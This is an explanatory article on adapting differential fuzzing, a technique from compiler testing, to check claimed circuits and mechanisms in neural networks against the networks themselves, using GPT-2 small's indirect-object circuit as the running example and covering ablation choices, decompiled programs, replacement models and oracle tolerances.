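# Differential fuzzing between a neural network and its claimed mechanism

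## Differential testing and circuit hypotheses

Differential fuzzing is a method of testing software in which a program generates many inputs, gives each one to two systems that should behave alike, and collects the inputs on which their outputs differ. It combines two older ideas, fuzzing and differential testing. Fuzzing means testing with many automatically generated inputs. Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin coined the word for a 1988 class project, in which random input crashed between a quarter and a third of the Unix utilities tested. Differential testing means giving the same input to two or more comparable systems and treating any difference in behaviour as a possible fault.

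Researchers can make the same comparison between a trained neural network and a proposed explanation of how it works. Such explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes reverse engineering as one of the field's two main approaches. Researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and then test those hypotheses. Differential fuzzing could be used for the testing step, but the term comes from software engineering. Interpretability researchers usually talk about evaluating a hypothesis for "faithfulness", meaning how closely it reproduces the network's behaviour, and they have adopted only some parts of the software method.

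### A second compiler as the oracle

McKeeman set out the method in *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), after several years of testing C compilers at the computer maker Digital. He started from the problem that a machine can easily produce a million test programs, but somebody still has to know what each one should print. Rerunning old tests after every change to the compiler shows whether a result has changed, which helps only if the earlier result was right. With a randomly generated program, there is rarely a shortcut to the answer, so the tester would have to trace by hand the same tedious steps that the computer takes.

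An oracle is the rule a tester uses to decide whether a result passes or fails. A crash is always a failure, so detecting one needs no elaborate oracle. It is harder to detect when a compiler silently computes the wrong number, so McKeeman compared its output with a second compiler's. If several C compilers receive the same program and one produces a different result, the tester has a candidate bug without having known the right answer beforehand. Muehlboeck and Henzinger, who apply a similar idea to monitoring programs while they run, describe the second program as an implicit specification of the first.

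Differential testing uses computer time to save human effort, and this works well because differences are rare. McKeeman compared it to particle physics, where researchers sift millions of events for a few interesting ones. His team found, for example, a compiler that rejected the legal expression 1==1==1, one that crashed on the constant 1E1000, and one that spent twenty minutes compiling a single shift operation. Most of the bugs were in the comparison compilers, not in Digital's own.

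Differential testing depends on several things, including the quality of the tests. Random characters almost never get past a compiler's first stage, so McKeeman's team built generators at seven levels of quality. The highest level produced programs that compile, run and print output worth comparing.

Differential testing can also produce false positives. The C Standard leaves some constructs unspecified or undefined, so two compilers can disagree and both be correct. Whenever outputs differed, the team regenerated the program with a check around each arithmetic operation and discarded the test if the program had broken a rule, for instance by shifting a number by more bits than it has.

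Another problem is noise in the test case, since a generated program of 500 or 600 lines may expose a bug that depends on only two or three of them. An automatic reducer tried 23 kinds of simplification, such as removing a statement or changing a constant to 1, and kept each change that preserved the fault. It usually reduced the program to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations. McKeeman's remaining problem, running compilers on different machines and gathering the results in one place, matters little for neural networks.

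McKeeman added the condition that differential testing suits software "whose quality is already under control". A team that already has a long list of known bugs gains nothing from an automated tool that finds more, and McKeeman's developers told him so. A typical reply to a generated test was "Nobody would do that".

### A network as a graph of parts

Most hypotheses about mechanisms concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a score called a logit for every token that might come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Inside the model, each token position carries a vector of numbers called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of component that work on it: attention heads, which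 mostly move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which transform the information at each position separately. Both kinds read from the residual stream and add their output back to it, so at any depth the stream equals the original input vector plus the outputs of all earlier components.

This additivity lets researchers draw the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers. Each node's output stays in the stream for later nodes to read, so an edge runs from each node to every node downstream of it. A circuit is a subgraph that is claimed to carry out a particular task.

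Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a whole task, defined by a dataset of examples, from circuits for a single prompt. Fuzzing is much more useful for a task-level circuit, because the claim covers many inputs, most of which nobody has examined.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known example, used again below, comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The proposed circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes and follows three steps: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first and write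 a signal marking the repetition into the residual stream. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the name mover heads' attention to both Johns. The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Among the remaining classes, previous-token and induction heads provide another way to detect the repetition, negative name movers make the name they attend to less likely to be output, and backup name movers take over the copying when the main name movers are disabled.

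The circuit's 26 heads cannot be run as a standalone program, because each one needs a residual stream filled by the whole network. Wang and colleagues therefore run all of GPT-2 small and ablate the heads outside the circuit, replacing their activations with values that carry no information about the particular sentence. They found that setting the activations to zero (zero ablation) gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant.

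They used mean ablation instead, replacing each head's activation with its average over other sentences. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would still carry the information that some name occurs twice, because every such sentence repeats a name. So they averaged over sentences built from the same templates with three unrelated names.

Another option is resample ablation, which takes the replacement from the network's run on one other input, the patch input. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies it edge by edge. If the edge from node X to node Y lies outside the circuit, the method subtracts X's contribution from Y's input and adds the contribution X makes on the patch input. Nodes connected to X by edges inside the circuit still receive the true value.

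*CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for circuit research, warns that the verdict on a circuit depends on the choice of ablation, which can even reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. The verdict also depends on which components researchers leave running. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads, so the "circuit" they tested included every MLP layer of GPT-2 small. Removing all the MLP layers after the first makes the model unable to do the task.

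### Agreement on average

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. For each sentence they took the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56. The circuit's average is 0.46, or 13 per cent, lower, so they report that it achieves 87 per cent of the model's performance.

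That figure compares two averages, which can match even when the individual cases do not. Suppose the network has logit differences of 2 and 5 on two sentences and the circuit has 5 and 2. Both average 3.5, but the circuit is off by 3 on each sentence. Wang and colleagues had reason to distrust the measure, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers scored about as well. They could, however, show more easily that this smaller circuit was incomplete.

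Later papers have refined the score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts a fully ablated model's score from both the circuit's score and the network's, then divides the circuit's result by the network's. A circuit that does no better than the ablated model gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1. The score is still an average over the dataset. According to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, earlier work had mostly compared circuits and networks on average. When they looked at the worst cases, they found large disagreements on ordinary IOI sentences.

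The logit difference also sees only two tokens. GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 49 per cent on these sentences, so a good deal of its probability goes to words that are neither name, and a circuit could get all of those wrong without any effect on the score. A common measure that takes in the whole output is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a distribution P (the network's) and a distribution Q (the circuit's) over the same outcomes, it is

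D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln( P(i) / Q(i) ),

where the sum runs over every outcome i. It measures how much more surprised, on average, an observer would be who expected Q when the outcomes in fact follow P. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

In a case with only two possible outcomes, the network gives Mary a probability of 0.9 and John 0.1, while the circuit gives Mary 0.6 and John 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), which is 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.23 nats. Swapping the network and circuit gives 0.31, so the order matters, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso put the network first.

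A small divergence also does not guarantee that the network and the circuit give the same answer. If the network assigns 0.55 to Mary and 0.45 to John, and the circuit assigns the reverse, the divergence is only 0.02 nats, but their top names differ. In the earlier case, their top name was the same even though the divergence was more than ten times as large.

KL divergence is defined for each input separately, as fuzzing requires, but researchers can also average it across inputs. *MechRL* (2026), for instance, rescales it into a faithfulness score from 0 for an empty circuit to 1 for a perfect match.

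### How the two practices line up

With the IOI circuit as the example, the parts of differential testing correspond as follows.

| Part | Testing a C compiler | Testing the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Reference system | A trusted compiler, such as the old release that a new one must replace | GPT-2 small, unmodified |
| Second implementation | The new or rival compiler | GPT-2 small with every head outside the circuit ablated |
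| Generator | A grammar that produces random C programs | Sentence templates with random names, places and objects |
| Oracle | Same output, unless the C Standard permits the difference | A limit on KL divergence or on the gap in logit difference, or a rule that both must prefer the same name |
| Coverage | Share of the compiler's statements that the tests execute | No obvious counterpart |

Much of what differential testing needs already exists for neural networks. Wang and colleagues had a generator and two systems to run, but they reported one average over all the inputs, whereas a software tester would have kept the individual inputs on which the two systems disagreed.

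The generator has to produce more than the table shows. McKeeman found that testers forget that a compiler's command-line options are also input. His first run with generated options exposed a compiler that could not compile its own header files. Similarly, under resample ablation, the same sentence can pass with one patch input and fail with another, so each test is a pair of sentences, and the generator needs to vary both.

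Statement coverage is hard to adapt usefully to neural networks. Software testers measure it because code that never ran was never tested. But a standard transformer like GPT-2 small runs every head and every MLP layer on every input, so the equivalent measure reaches 100 per cent on the first sentence and gives the tester no information.

McKeeman's condition about quality is also a problem here. Two good compilers produce identical output on nearly every program, but a network and a circuit return real numbers that almost never match exactly. Barez and colleagues also estimate that a circuit typically explains only 60 to 80 per cent of behavioural variance. A tester who flagged every difference would flag almost every sentence. The oracle therefore needs a tolerance, and the number of discrepancies depends heavily on where the researcher sets it.

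The two practices differ most in which side can be wrong. When two C compilers disagree, either may be wrong, or neither, and the tester checks the C Standard to find out. For a hypothesis about GPT-2 small, the network itself is the standard, so a genuine discrepancy always counts against the hypothesis. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the researcher must then improve either the division of the network into parts or the description of what the parts do.

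This holds even when the network gets the task wrong. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name in 0.7 per cent of IOI sentences, or roughly 700 in 100,000. The three-step recipe of finding the names, dropping the repeated one and outputting the other never makes that mistake. It does the task better than the network, but those 700 or so sentences are counterexamples to it as an account of the network. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, therefore score a circuit against the model's own choice and ignore the correct answer. Compiler testers worry that two compilers will share a bug, because the compilers then agree and the bug goes unnoticed. That worry doesn't apply here, since a circuit is supposed to reproduce the network's mistakes.

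Software engineers do sometimes treat one side as the standard. McKeeman mentions a company that retires an old compiler and needs the new one to duplicate its behaviour, so the tester flags every departure, "correct or not". Gulzar, Zhu and Han's survey of 117 Google engineers, *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, found the same arrangement in daily use. The team trusts a "base" version, and a modified "test" version has to match it. The likeness is close but incomplete, because a Google engineer may have changed the program's behaviour on purpose, in which case a difference in output is expected.

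Still, a discrepancy may not be due to an error in the hypothesis, because the test runs the hypothesis together with an ablation. Zero ablation, for example, may break a head inside the circuit by removing a constant that the head depends on. The resulting discrepancy comes from how the researcher tested the hypothesis and is little evidence against the hypothesis itself.

McKeeman also used the C Standard to decide which differences to ignore. Nobody has written such a document for GPT-2 small, so the researcher has to state, before seeing the results, which inputs the hypothesis covers (the domain of the claim) and how large a gap the oracle will allow. Otherwise a defender of the hypothesis can dismiss any sentence that counts against it as outside its domain.

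## Turning a claimed mechanism into something that runs

A differential test needs two systems that each take an input and return an output. Researchers usually publish a mechanism as a diagram of heads and arrows or a few paragraphs of explanation, neither of which can be run, so someone first has to turn the claim into a runnable hypothesis. They can ablate the rest of the network, extract a program from the weights, replace parts of the network with more readable substitutes, or write code from the description. Each method involves choices that the original claim did not specify, and those choices can create or hide a discrepancy between the network and the mechanism.

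### Running the circuit inside the network

M(x) is the network's output on an input x. Under resample ablation the circuit's output depends on two inputs, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso write it as C(x, x′), the output on x when everything outside the circuit takes its value from the patch input x′.

To compute it, researchers first run the unmodified network on x′ and store every node's output. Then they run it on x and swap in the stored contribution on every edge outside the circuit.

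Suppose that on x a node Y receives 2.0 from head A and 0.5 from head B, and that on x′ head A contributes 0.4. (The real contributions are vectors, but single numbers are enough to show the arithmetic.) If the edge from A to Y is outside the circuit and the edge from B is inside, Y receives 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 instead of 2.5. Another node whose edge from A is inside the circuit still receives 2.0 from A. Attention heads have three separate inputs, the query, key and value. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. An edge into a head can therefore belong to the circuit for one input and not for the others.

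A circuit that contains every edge gives C(x, x′) = M(x) for any x′, while a circuit with no edges gives C(x, x′) = M(x′), the network's answer to the wrong sentence. A good circuit has few edges and still gives something close to M(x) for any x′.

### What to put in place of the missing parts

Zero and mean ablation insert the same constant on every input, so the circuit's output depends on x alone. This simplifies testing, but the choice of constant still matters because replacing a component's output can do harm in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion removes information about x that later components needed, which is the effect a circuit test should measure. Spoofing inserts false information. If a head's replacement value comes from a sentence in which Tom is the repeated name, later heads may behave as though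 Tom were in the current sentence. They may also receive a mixture of signals that never occurred in training.

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(x; a), M(x) ) ].

Here M(x; a) is the network's output on x with the component fixed at a, L measures how far that is from the normal output, and E is the average over the task's inputs. No formula gives a* directly, so the search starts from the component's mean and improves it by gradient descent, the method used to train networks.

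On average, optimal ablation cannot do more harm than zero, mean or resample ablation of the same component, because it uses the constant that does the least average harm. Zero and mean ablation also use constants. Resample ablation picks a value at random, independently of x, and the average harm from random values cannot be lower than the harm from the best constant. None of these methods leaves any information about x in the component, so any harm beyond the optimal level must come from spoofing.

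Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI sentences. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33 per cent as much harm as mean ablation, 18 per cent as much as resample ablation and 11 per cent as much as zero ablation. A tester who uses resample ablation should therefore expect many discrepancies caused by the patch input rather than by a gap in the circuit.

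Optimal ablation reduces those false alarms, but researchers choose its constants to make the ablated network agree with the original, so they partly fit the hypothesis to the system they are testing it against. Another way to limit spoofing is to choose a patch sentence that matches x in everything except the names. Li and Janson point out that the replacement values may then contain useful information about x, which the circuit receives without having to compute it.

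### How the choice changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the IOI circuit under several procedures in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, the best-known demonstration of the problem. Wang and colleagues had got their figure of 87 per cent by mean-ablating whole heads, leaving each circuit head intact only at the token positions where the circuit uses it.

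When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of heads, the score rose substantially. When they ablated edges at specific token positions, the procedure closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, the median score was well over 100 per cent, so the circuit scored the correct name above the wrong one by a wider margin than the network did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ignoring token positions lowered them further. Some procedures produced scores below zero because the circuit scored the wrong name higher.

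Smaller details also affected the score. It rose with the number of sentences used to compute the mean, and it was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. It was also higher when researchers calculated a percentage for each sentence and then averaged the percentages, instead of dividing one average by the other. Some individual sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the denominator, the network's own logit difference, is close to zero.

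Part of this is more than noise, because different ablations test different claims. Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies between the task's inputs. Every IOI sentence calls for a name at the end, so the replacement values still carry the signal that a name is due. Zero ablation removes that signal too. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for those who take that decision as given. They found the same effect in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, where one edge carried only word positions. The circuit needed that edge under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

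The choice of ablation also affects which circuit researchers find. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that its circuits needed more components to keep their performance under zero ablation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard ran an automatic circuit-finding method on Meta's language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One task was to complete a sentence such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year. With resample ablation, the method found a circuit that gave a different answer from the network on 20 per cent of inputs. With a separate mean for each token position, it found a circuit twice as large that differed on 41 per cent. On the IOI task, the same change raised the figure from 69 to 82 per cent.

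To turn "the IOI circuit" into a runnable hypothesis, the tester also has to specify the replacement values, whether they apply to heads or edges, and at which token positions they apply. A tester who changes any of these after seeing a discrepancy is testing a different hypothesis.

### Decompiling a network into a program

A program can run without the network, so it needs no ablation at test time. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) automatically extract programs from small transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, and their version is called D-RASP.

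A D-RASP program starts with two variables, one recording the token at each position and the other recording the position itself. It has four main operations. Select gives a score to each pair of positions, as an attention head does. Aggregate uses those scores to take a weighted average of a variable over the current and earlier positions. An element-wise operation applies a function at each position separately, like an MLP layer. Project turns a variable into logits.

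The method first rewrites the transformer in this language. In the original transformer, layer normalisation repeatedly rescales the residual stream by a factor that depends on the stream's current contents. Huang and colleagues prove that the rewritten program gives exactly the same outputs as the transformer, provided that a fixed factor could replace this one without changing the result.

The exact program is usually far too long to read, because each route that information can take through the attention heads gets its own variable. Huang and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer of four heads to find the most frequent character in a string, and its translation has 56 lines. The translation of a four-layer version for the same task has 16,201,616 lines. The number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 before the first layer to 2,000 before the fourth. Each of the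 fourth layer's four heads needs a select line for every pair of variables, which accounts for 16 million of the lines (4 × 2,000 × 2,000).

The second step is to prune the program. Huang and colleagues attach a gate to each connection and train the gates to keep the program's output close to the network's, as measured by KL divergence, with a penalty for keeping connections. They prune in stages to avoid writing out all 16 million lines. Where possible, they replace the remaining learned tables of numbers with simple operations from a library, such as "select the positions that hold the same token as this one".

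They count a program as a success if its "match accuracy" is at least 90 per cent. An input counts as a match only if the program's top prediction equals the network's at every position where the network was trained to give an answer. They take the shortest program that passes.

Both programs for finding the most frequent character shrank to the same three lines, which compute how often each character occurs, use those frequencies as the logits, and convert them to probabilities. Another network had learned to copy strings with no repeated tokens. Its program labels each position with the token before it, then finds the position whose label matches the current token and outputs the token there.

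The method's success depended mostly on whether the network generalised to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Networks for eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and counting, stayed accurate on the longer inputs, and the method produced a program for all eight. Networks also generalised on 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets), and the method succeeded on nine of these. On the other five, fixing the layer-normalisation factor broke the match. In this main set of experiments, the method failed on every network that did not generalise.

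The pattern was less consistent when Huang and colleagues retrained the eight algorithmic networks from ten random starting points each. On one task the method decompiled two networks even though none of the ten generalised, and on another all ten generalised but the method decompiled only seven. They also took six networks that were almost perfect up to length 50 but failed beyond it, and required a match only on the shorter inputs. The method could then decompile three of the six. The resulting programs do not match the networks on longer strings, so they cannot explain why the networks fail there.

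Programs have a clear advantage over circuits for fuzzing because the generator can vary the inputs much more. A D-RASP program accepts strings of different lengths, while a circuit is usually tied to a sentence template and to particular positions in it. The 90 per cent threshold, which Huang and colleagues chose by common sense, lets a program pass while it disagrees with the network on one random input in ten, and a differential tester would start with those inputs.

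A program that runs may still contain parts that nobody fully understands. In the program for sorting a list of integers, no library operation could replace one of the element-wise functions, so that line still contains a small learned network. Huang and colleagues concluded from its behaviour on twelve sample inputs that it picks out the largest entry. Running the program tests the learned function but not that description.

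All of these networks are small and trained on a single task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program, though it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

### Replacement models

For larger language models, researchers have replaced some parts and left the rest running. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers using units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can recognise. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed MLP output at that layer and every later one.

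Replacing every MLP layer with the transcoder's reconstruction, while keeping the attention heads, gives a replacement model that runs on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer language model, using only prompts where the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident, which left out the easy ones. With the largest transcoder, the replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of these prompts. Errors build up because each layer's reconstruction feeds into the next, and the transcoder soon receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

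A replacement model that is wrong half the time would overwhelm a tester with discrepancies. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. It reuses the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run on that prompt, and adds an error term at each layer equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction. A later replication, Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, also distinguishes between full and local replacement models.

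The local model matches the original exactly on its prompt because the error terms correct any difference. Comparing outputs on that prompt therefore can't test the claimed mechanism, and a new prompt needs new error terms. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the two models may still use different mechanisms. They check this by changing features inside the original model and seeing whether its other activations and its output respond as predicted. Unlike the local model, the full replacement model suits ordinary fuzzing, because it makes predictions on new prompts without having to be prepared for each one.

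### Coding a written description

Many mechanisms exist only as prose, such as the three-step account of the IOI circuit. A few lines of code can carry out those steps, but the programmer has to decide things the description leaves open, such as whether "Paris" counts as a name and what the program should output if two names are left after it discards the repeated one. The description also gives a single answer, while GPT-2 small gives a probability for every token, so the programmer must either invent probabilities or compare only the top answers.

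Each of these decisions can cause a discrepancy unrelated to the mechanism. One way to find these decisions is to have several people code the same description independently, though this is so far only an inference from software practice. Where their programs give different outputs, the description is too loose to test. Writing several versions used to be expensive, but according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to write that people have started to generate many versions from one specification.

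### How independent the second implementation is

Differential testing is most informative when the two implementations have little in common beyond their task. Software engineers once hoped that having separate teams write the implementations would make them different enough. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting one another, and the finished system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. The calculations behind this method assume that the teams' mistakes are unrelated.

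The classic test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. All the students worked from the same specification, which had been corrected after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th version that they had good reason to trust.

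Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, we would expect only about 126 such inputs from the individual failure rates. Eight programs failed at once on two occasions.

Roughly half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles where they should have compared the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Neither mistake came from the specification. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They caution that their result comes from one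 small application and may not hold for others.

In a circuit test, it is harmless for the network and the hypothesis to make the same mistakes on the task. The danger is that they agree because of something else they share, rather than because the hypothesis is right. A hypothesis often has far more in common with its network than the students' programs had with each other.

An ablated network shares the most with the original network. The heads in the IOI circuit, for example, are GPT-2 small's own, with their original weights. Suppose researchers say that the name mover heads copy names, but the heads actually copy any capitalised word. The ablated network runs the same heads under either description, so no input could expose the error. This kind of test can show that heads or edges are missing from the circuit, but not that the researchers have misunderstood what the heads do.

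A decompiled program shows most of its operations explicitly, so that kind of mistake is easier to spot. Its weakness is that Huang and colleagues adjust the gates and normalisation factors until the program's outputs match the network's, so the program may match for the wrong reasons on the kind of input they used. The three programs that work only up to length 50 are an example. Testing them on longer strings reveals the problem immediately, whereas testing them on more random strings of the original lengths would not have.

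In a local replacement model, if the features miss a step of the computation, the error terms supply its result and the output still matches. The model also copies its attention patterns from the original network, so a mistaken account of why a head attends to a particular word doesn't affect the output.

Code written from prose is the most independent of the four, since it contains none of the network's weights and nobody has fitted it to the network's outputs. But it still solves the same task as the network, and GPT-2 small rarely gets an IOI sentence wrong, so any program that solves the task will nearly always pick the same name, even if its method is very different. The two sides agree because the inputs are easy, whereas Knight and Leveson's programs failed together on hard ones. A programmer who knows the right answer may also fill gaps in the description in whatever way produces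 it, so that the hypothesis gets credit for what the programmer knew.

Follow-up work on the students' programs gives some reason to keep testing even when the two sides have a lot in common. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, reported with Susan Brilliant that related faults in two programs usually caused failures on partly overlapping sets of inputs, so comparing the programs would reveal each fault if the tester tried enough inputs. The same may be true of a wrong hypothesis that has been fitted to a network. More testing does not help with an error that the conversion has removed from the test, such as a wrong description of a head that runs with its original weights.

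## Deciding what counts as a disagreement

Once the network and the hypothesis both run, the tester needs a rule for when their outputs count as different. Barr, Harman and colleagues argue in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that this step holds back automated testing in general. Researchers have worked for decades on generating test inputs and put much less effort into checking the results.

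An oracle may be partial, meaning it gives no verdict on some inputs. A circuit's oracle should give none on inputs outside the domain of the claim. Barr and colleagues compare real oracles with a hypothetical one that is always right. An oracle is sound if it accepts only behavior that the hypothetical oracle would accept, so an unsound oracle misses faults. It is complete if it accepts all such behavior, so an incomplete oracle raises false alarms. In general, no oracle can avoid both problems.

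McKeeman's second compiler is what Barr and colleagues call a pseudo-oracle, an independently written version of the same program. Davis and Weyuker introduced the idea for programs written to find an answer that nobody knows yet. When testing a circuit, the tester can get the answer by running the network, but still has to decide how close the circuit's output must be to it.

### Tolerances in numerical software

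Compiler testers can mostly demand identical output, except in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can differ. McKeeman was not interested in rounding differences, so his generated programs printed only a few significant digits of each floating-point number.

Deep-learning libraries output almost only floating-point numbers, so their testers set a tolerance. In *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing*, Duan, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared functions that should do the same job in seven libraries, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, and flagged any two numbers more than 0.001 apart. They had separate rules for infinity and for NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as 0/0), which both outputs had to contain in the same places. They reported 72 discrepancies, of which developers have confirmed 25.

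Some false alarms still get through. *Enhancing Differential Testing With LLMs For Testing Deep Learning Libraries* (2024) reports eight caused by one library calculating in 32-bit precision and the other in 16-bit, and 14 caused by libraries treating values such as NaN differently. A tolerance can also hide the source of a fault, because a difference too small to flag after one operation may grow into a large one after the next (*Subgraph-Oriented Testing for Deep Learning Libraries*, 2024).

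*Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) shows that a fixed tolerance can be both too loose and too strict for testing GPU kernels, the short programs that carry out a neural network's operations on graphics chips. Tests usually allow a difference of up to a constant plus a fraction of the reference value. One test in vLLM, a library for running language models, set both the constant and the fraction to 0.5 in most cases while a memory error was corrupting some outputs. PyTorch's default tolerances flagged 24 per cent of correct runs of kernels from another library, often because the reference was less accurate than the kernel. For one kernel, correct versions needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary inputs and 0.125 on the most awkward ones. In the histories of 11 libraries, developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them.

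Shi calculates a separate tolerance for each output from the arithmetic that the kernel performs on that input. This method caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed rules each caught between 59 and 83.

Circuit testers can't calculate a tolerance in the same way. The gap between a circuit and its network comes mainly from the components the circuit leaves out, and no theory gives how large that gap should be for a good circuit. The drift Shi found is one more reason to set the tolerance before running the test.

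Rounding sets a lower limit on the tolerance. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, found that standard formulas for KL divergence return mostly noise when two distributions are closer than about 10⁻⁷ nats in 32-bit arithmetic, or 10⁻³ in 16-bit. The computed value can be negative, and the usual advice to replace negative values with zero hides the error without fixing it. These errors affected between 19 and 59 per cent of the scores Yang and colleagues computed for edges in GPT-2 circuits. They matter when a researcher ranks edges that each have a tiny effect, or checks a program that should match its network almost exactly. They are too small to affect the result for the IOI circuit as a whole, which uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found to be 5.15 nats from GPT-2 small on average under resample ablation.

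### Four ways to compare outputs

The simplest oracle checks whether the circuit and the network give the same top answer. It needs no tolerance, and its failures are easy to understand. But it ignores confidence, so a circuit passes if it gives "Mary" a probability of 51 per cent where the network gives 99. Researchers often compare only a short list of candidates, such as the two names in an IOI sentence, and then the oracle also misses cases where the circuit's top answer is a word outside that list.

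Comparing logit differences takes confidence into account, but only between the two tokens the researcher has picked. The sign of the gap also matters, because a circuit can favour the right name more strongly than the network does. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, met this problem with ACDC, their algorithm that finds a circuit by removing edges one at a time. When an early version tried to maximise the logit difference on IOI sentences, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within one run, while the network's was 3.55. Whether ACDC kept a component could then depend on whether the circuit's logit difference was above or below the network's at that point in the run.

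Normalised faithfulness, usually written F, is the score mentioned earlier that gives a fully ablated network 0 and a perfect circuit 1. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

F = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) ),

where m is the average logit difference, C the circuit, M the full network and ∅ the network with every component ablated. As *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains, F rises above 1 when the circuit outscores the network and falls below 0 when it does worse than the fully ablated one.

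Errors in opposite directions cancel in F, as they do in the plain average. The invented example below has three IOI sentences, and on the third the network prefers the wrong name. The last column gives the KL divergence between the network and the circuit, computed over only the two names.

| Sentence | Network's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit minus network | Same name? | KL divergence (nats) |
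|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | −2 | Yes | 0.07 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | −2 | Yes | 0.17 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | +4 | No | 1.66 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 0 | | 0.63 |

Both averages are 2, so F is 1 unless the ablated network also scores 2, which makes F undefined. Yet the circuit differs from the network by at least 2 logits on every sentence, and it gets the third sentence right where the network gets it wrong. The average absolute gap would reveal the problem, since it is 2.67. Miller and colleagues found this pattern in the real IOI circuit, which matches GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual sentences. They warn that a circuit chosen for its average score may be partly optimised to balance very high scores against very low ones.

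Agreement on one input does little to prove that a circuit matches the network. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that a circuit may compute a very different function from the network and happen to agree with it on that input. A tester therefore needs to test many inputs and judge each one separately.

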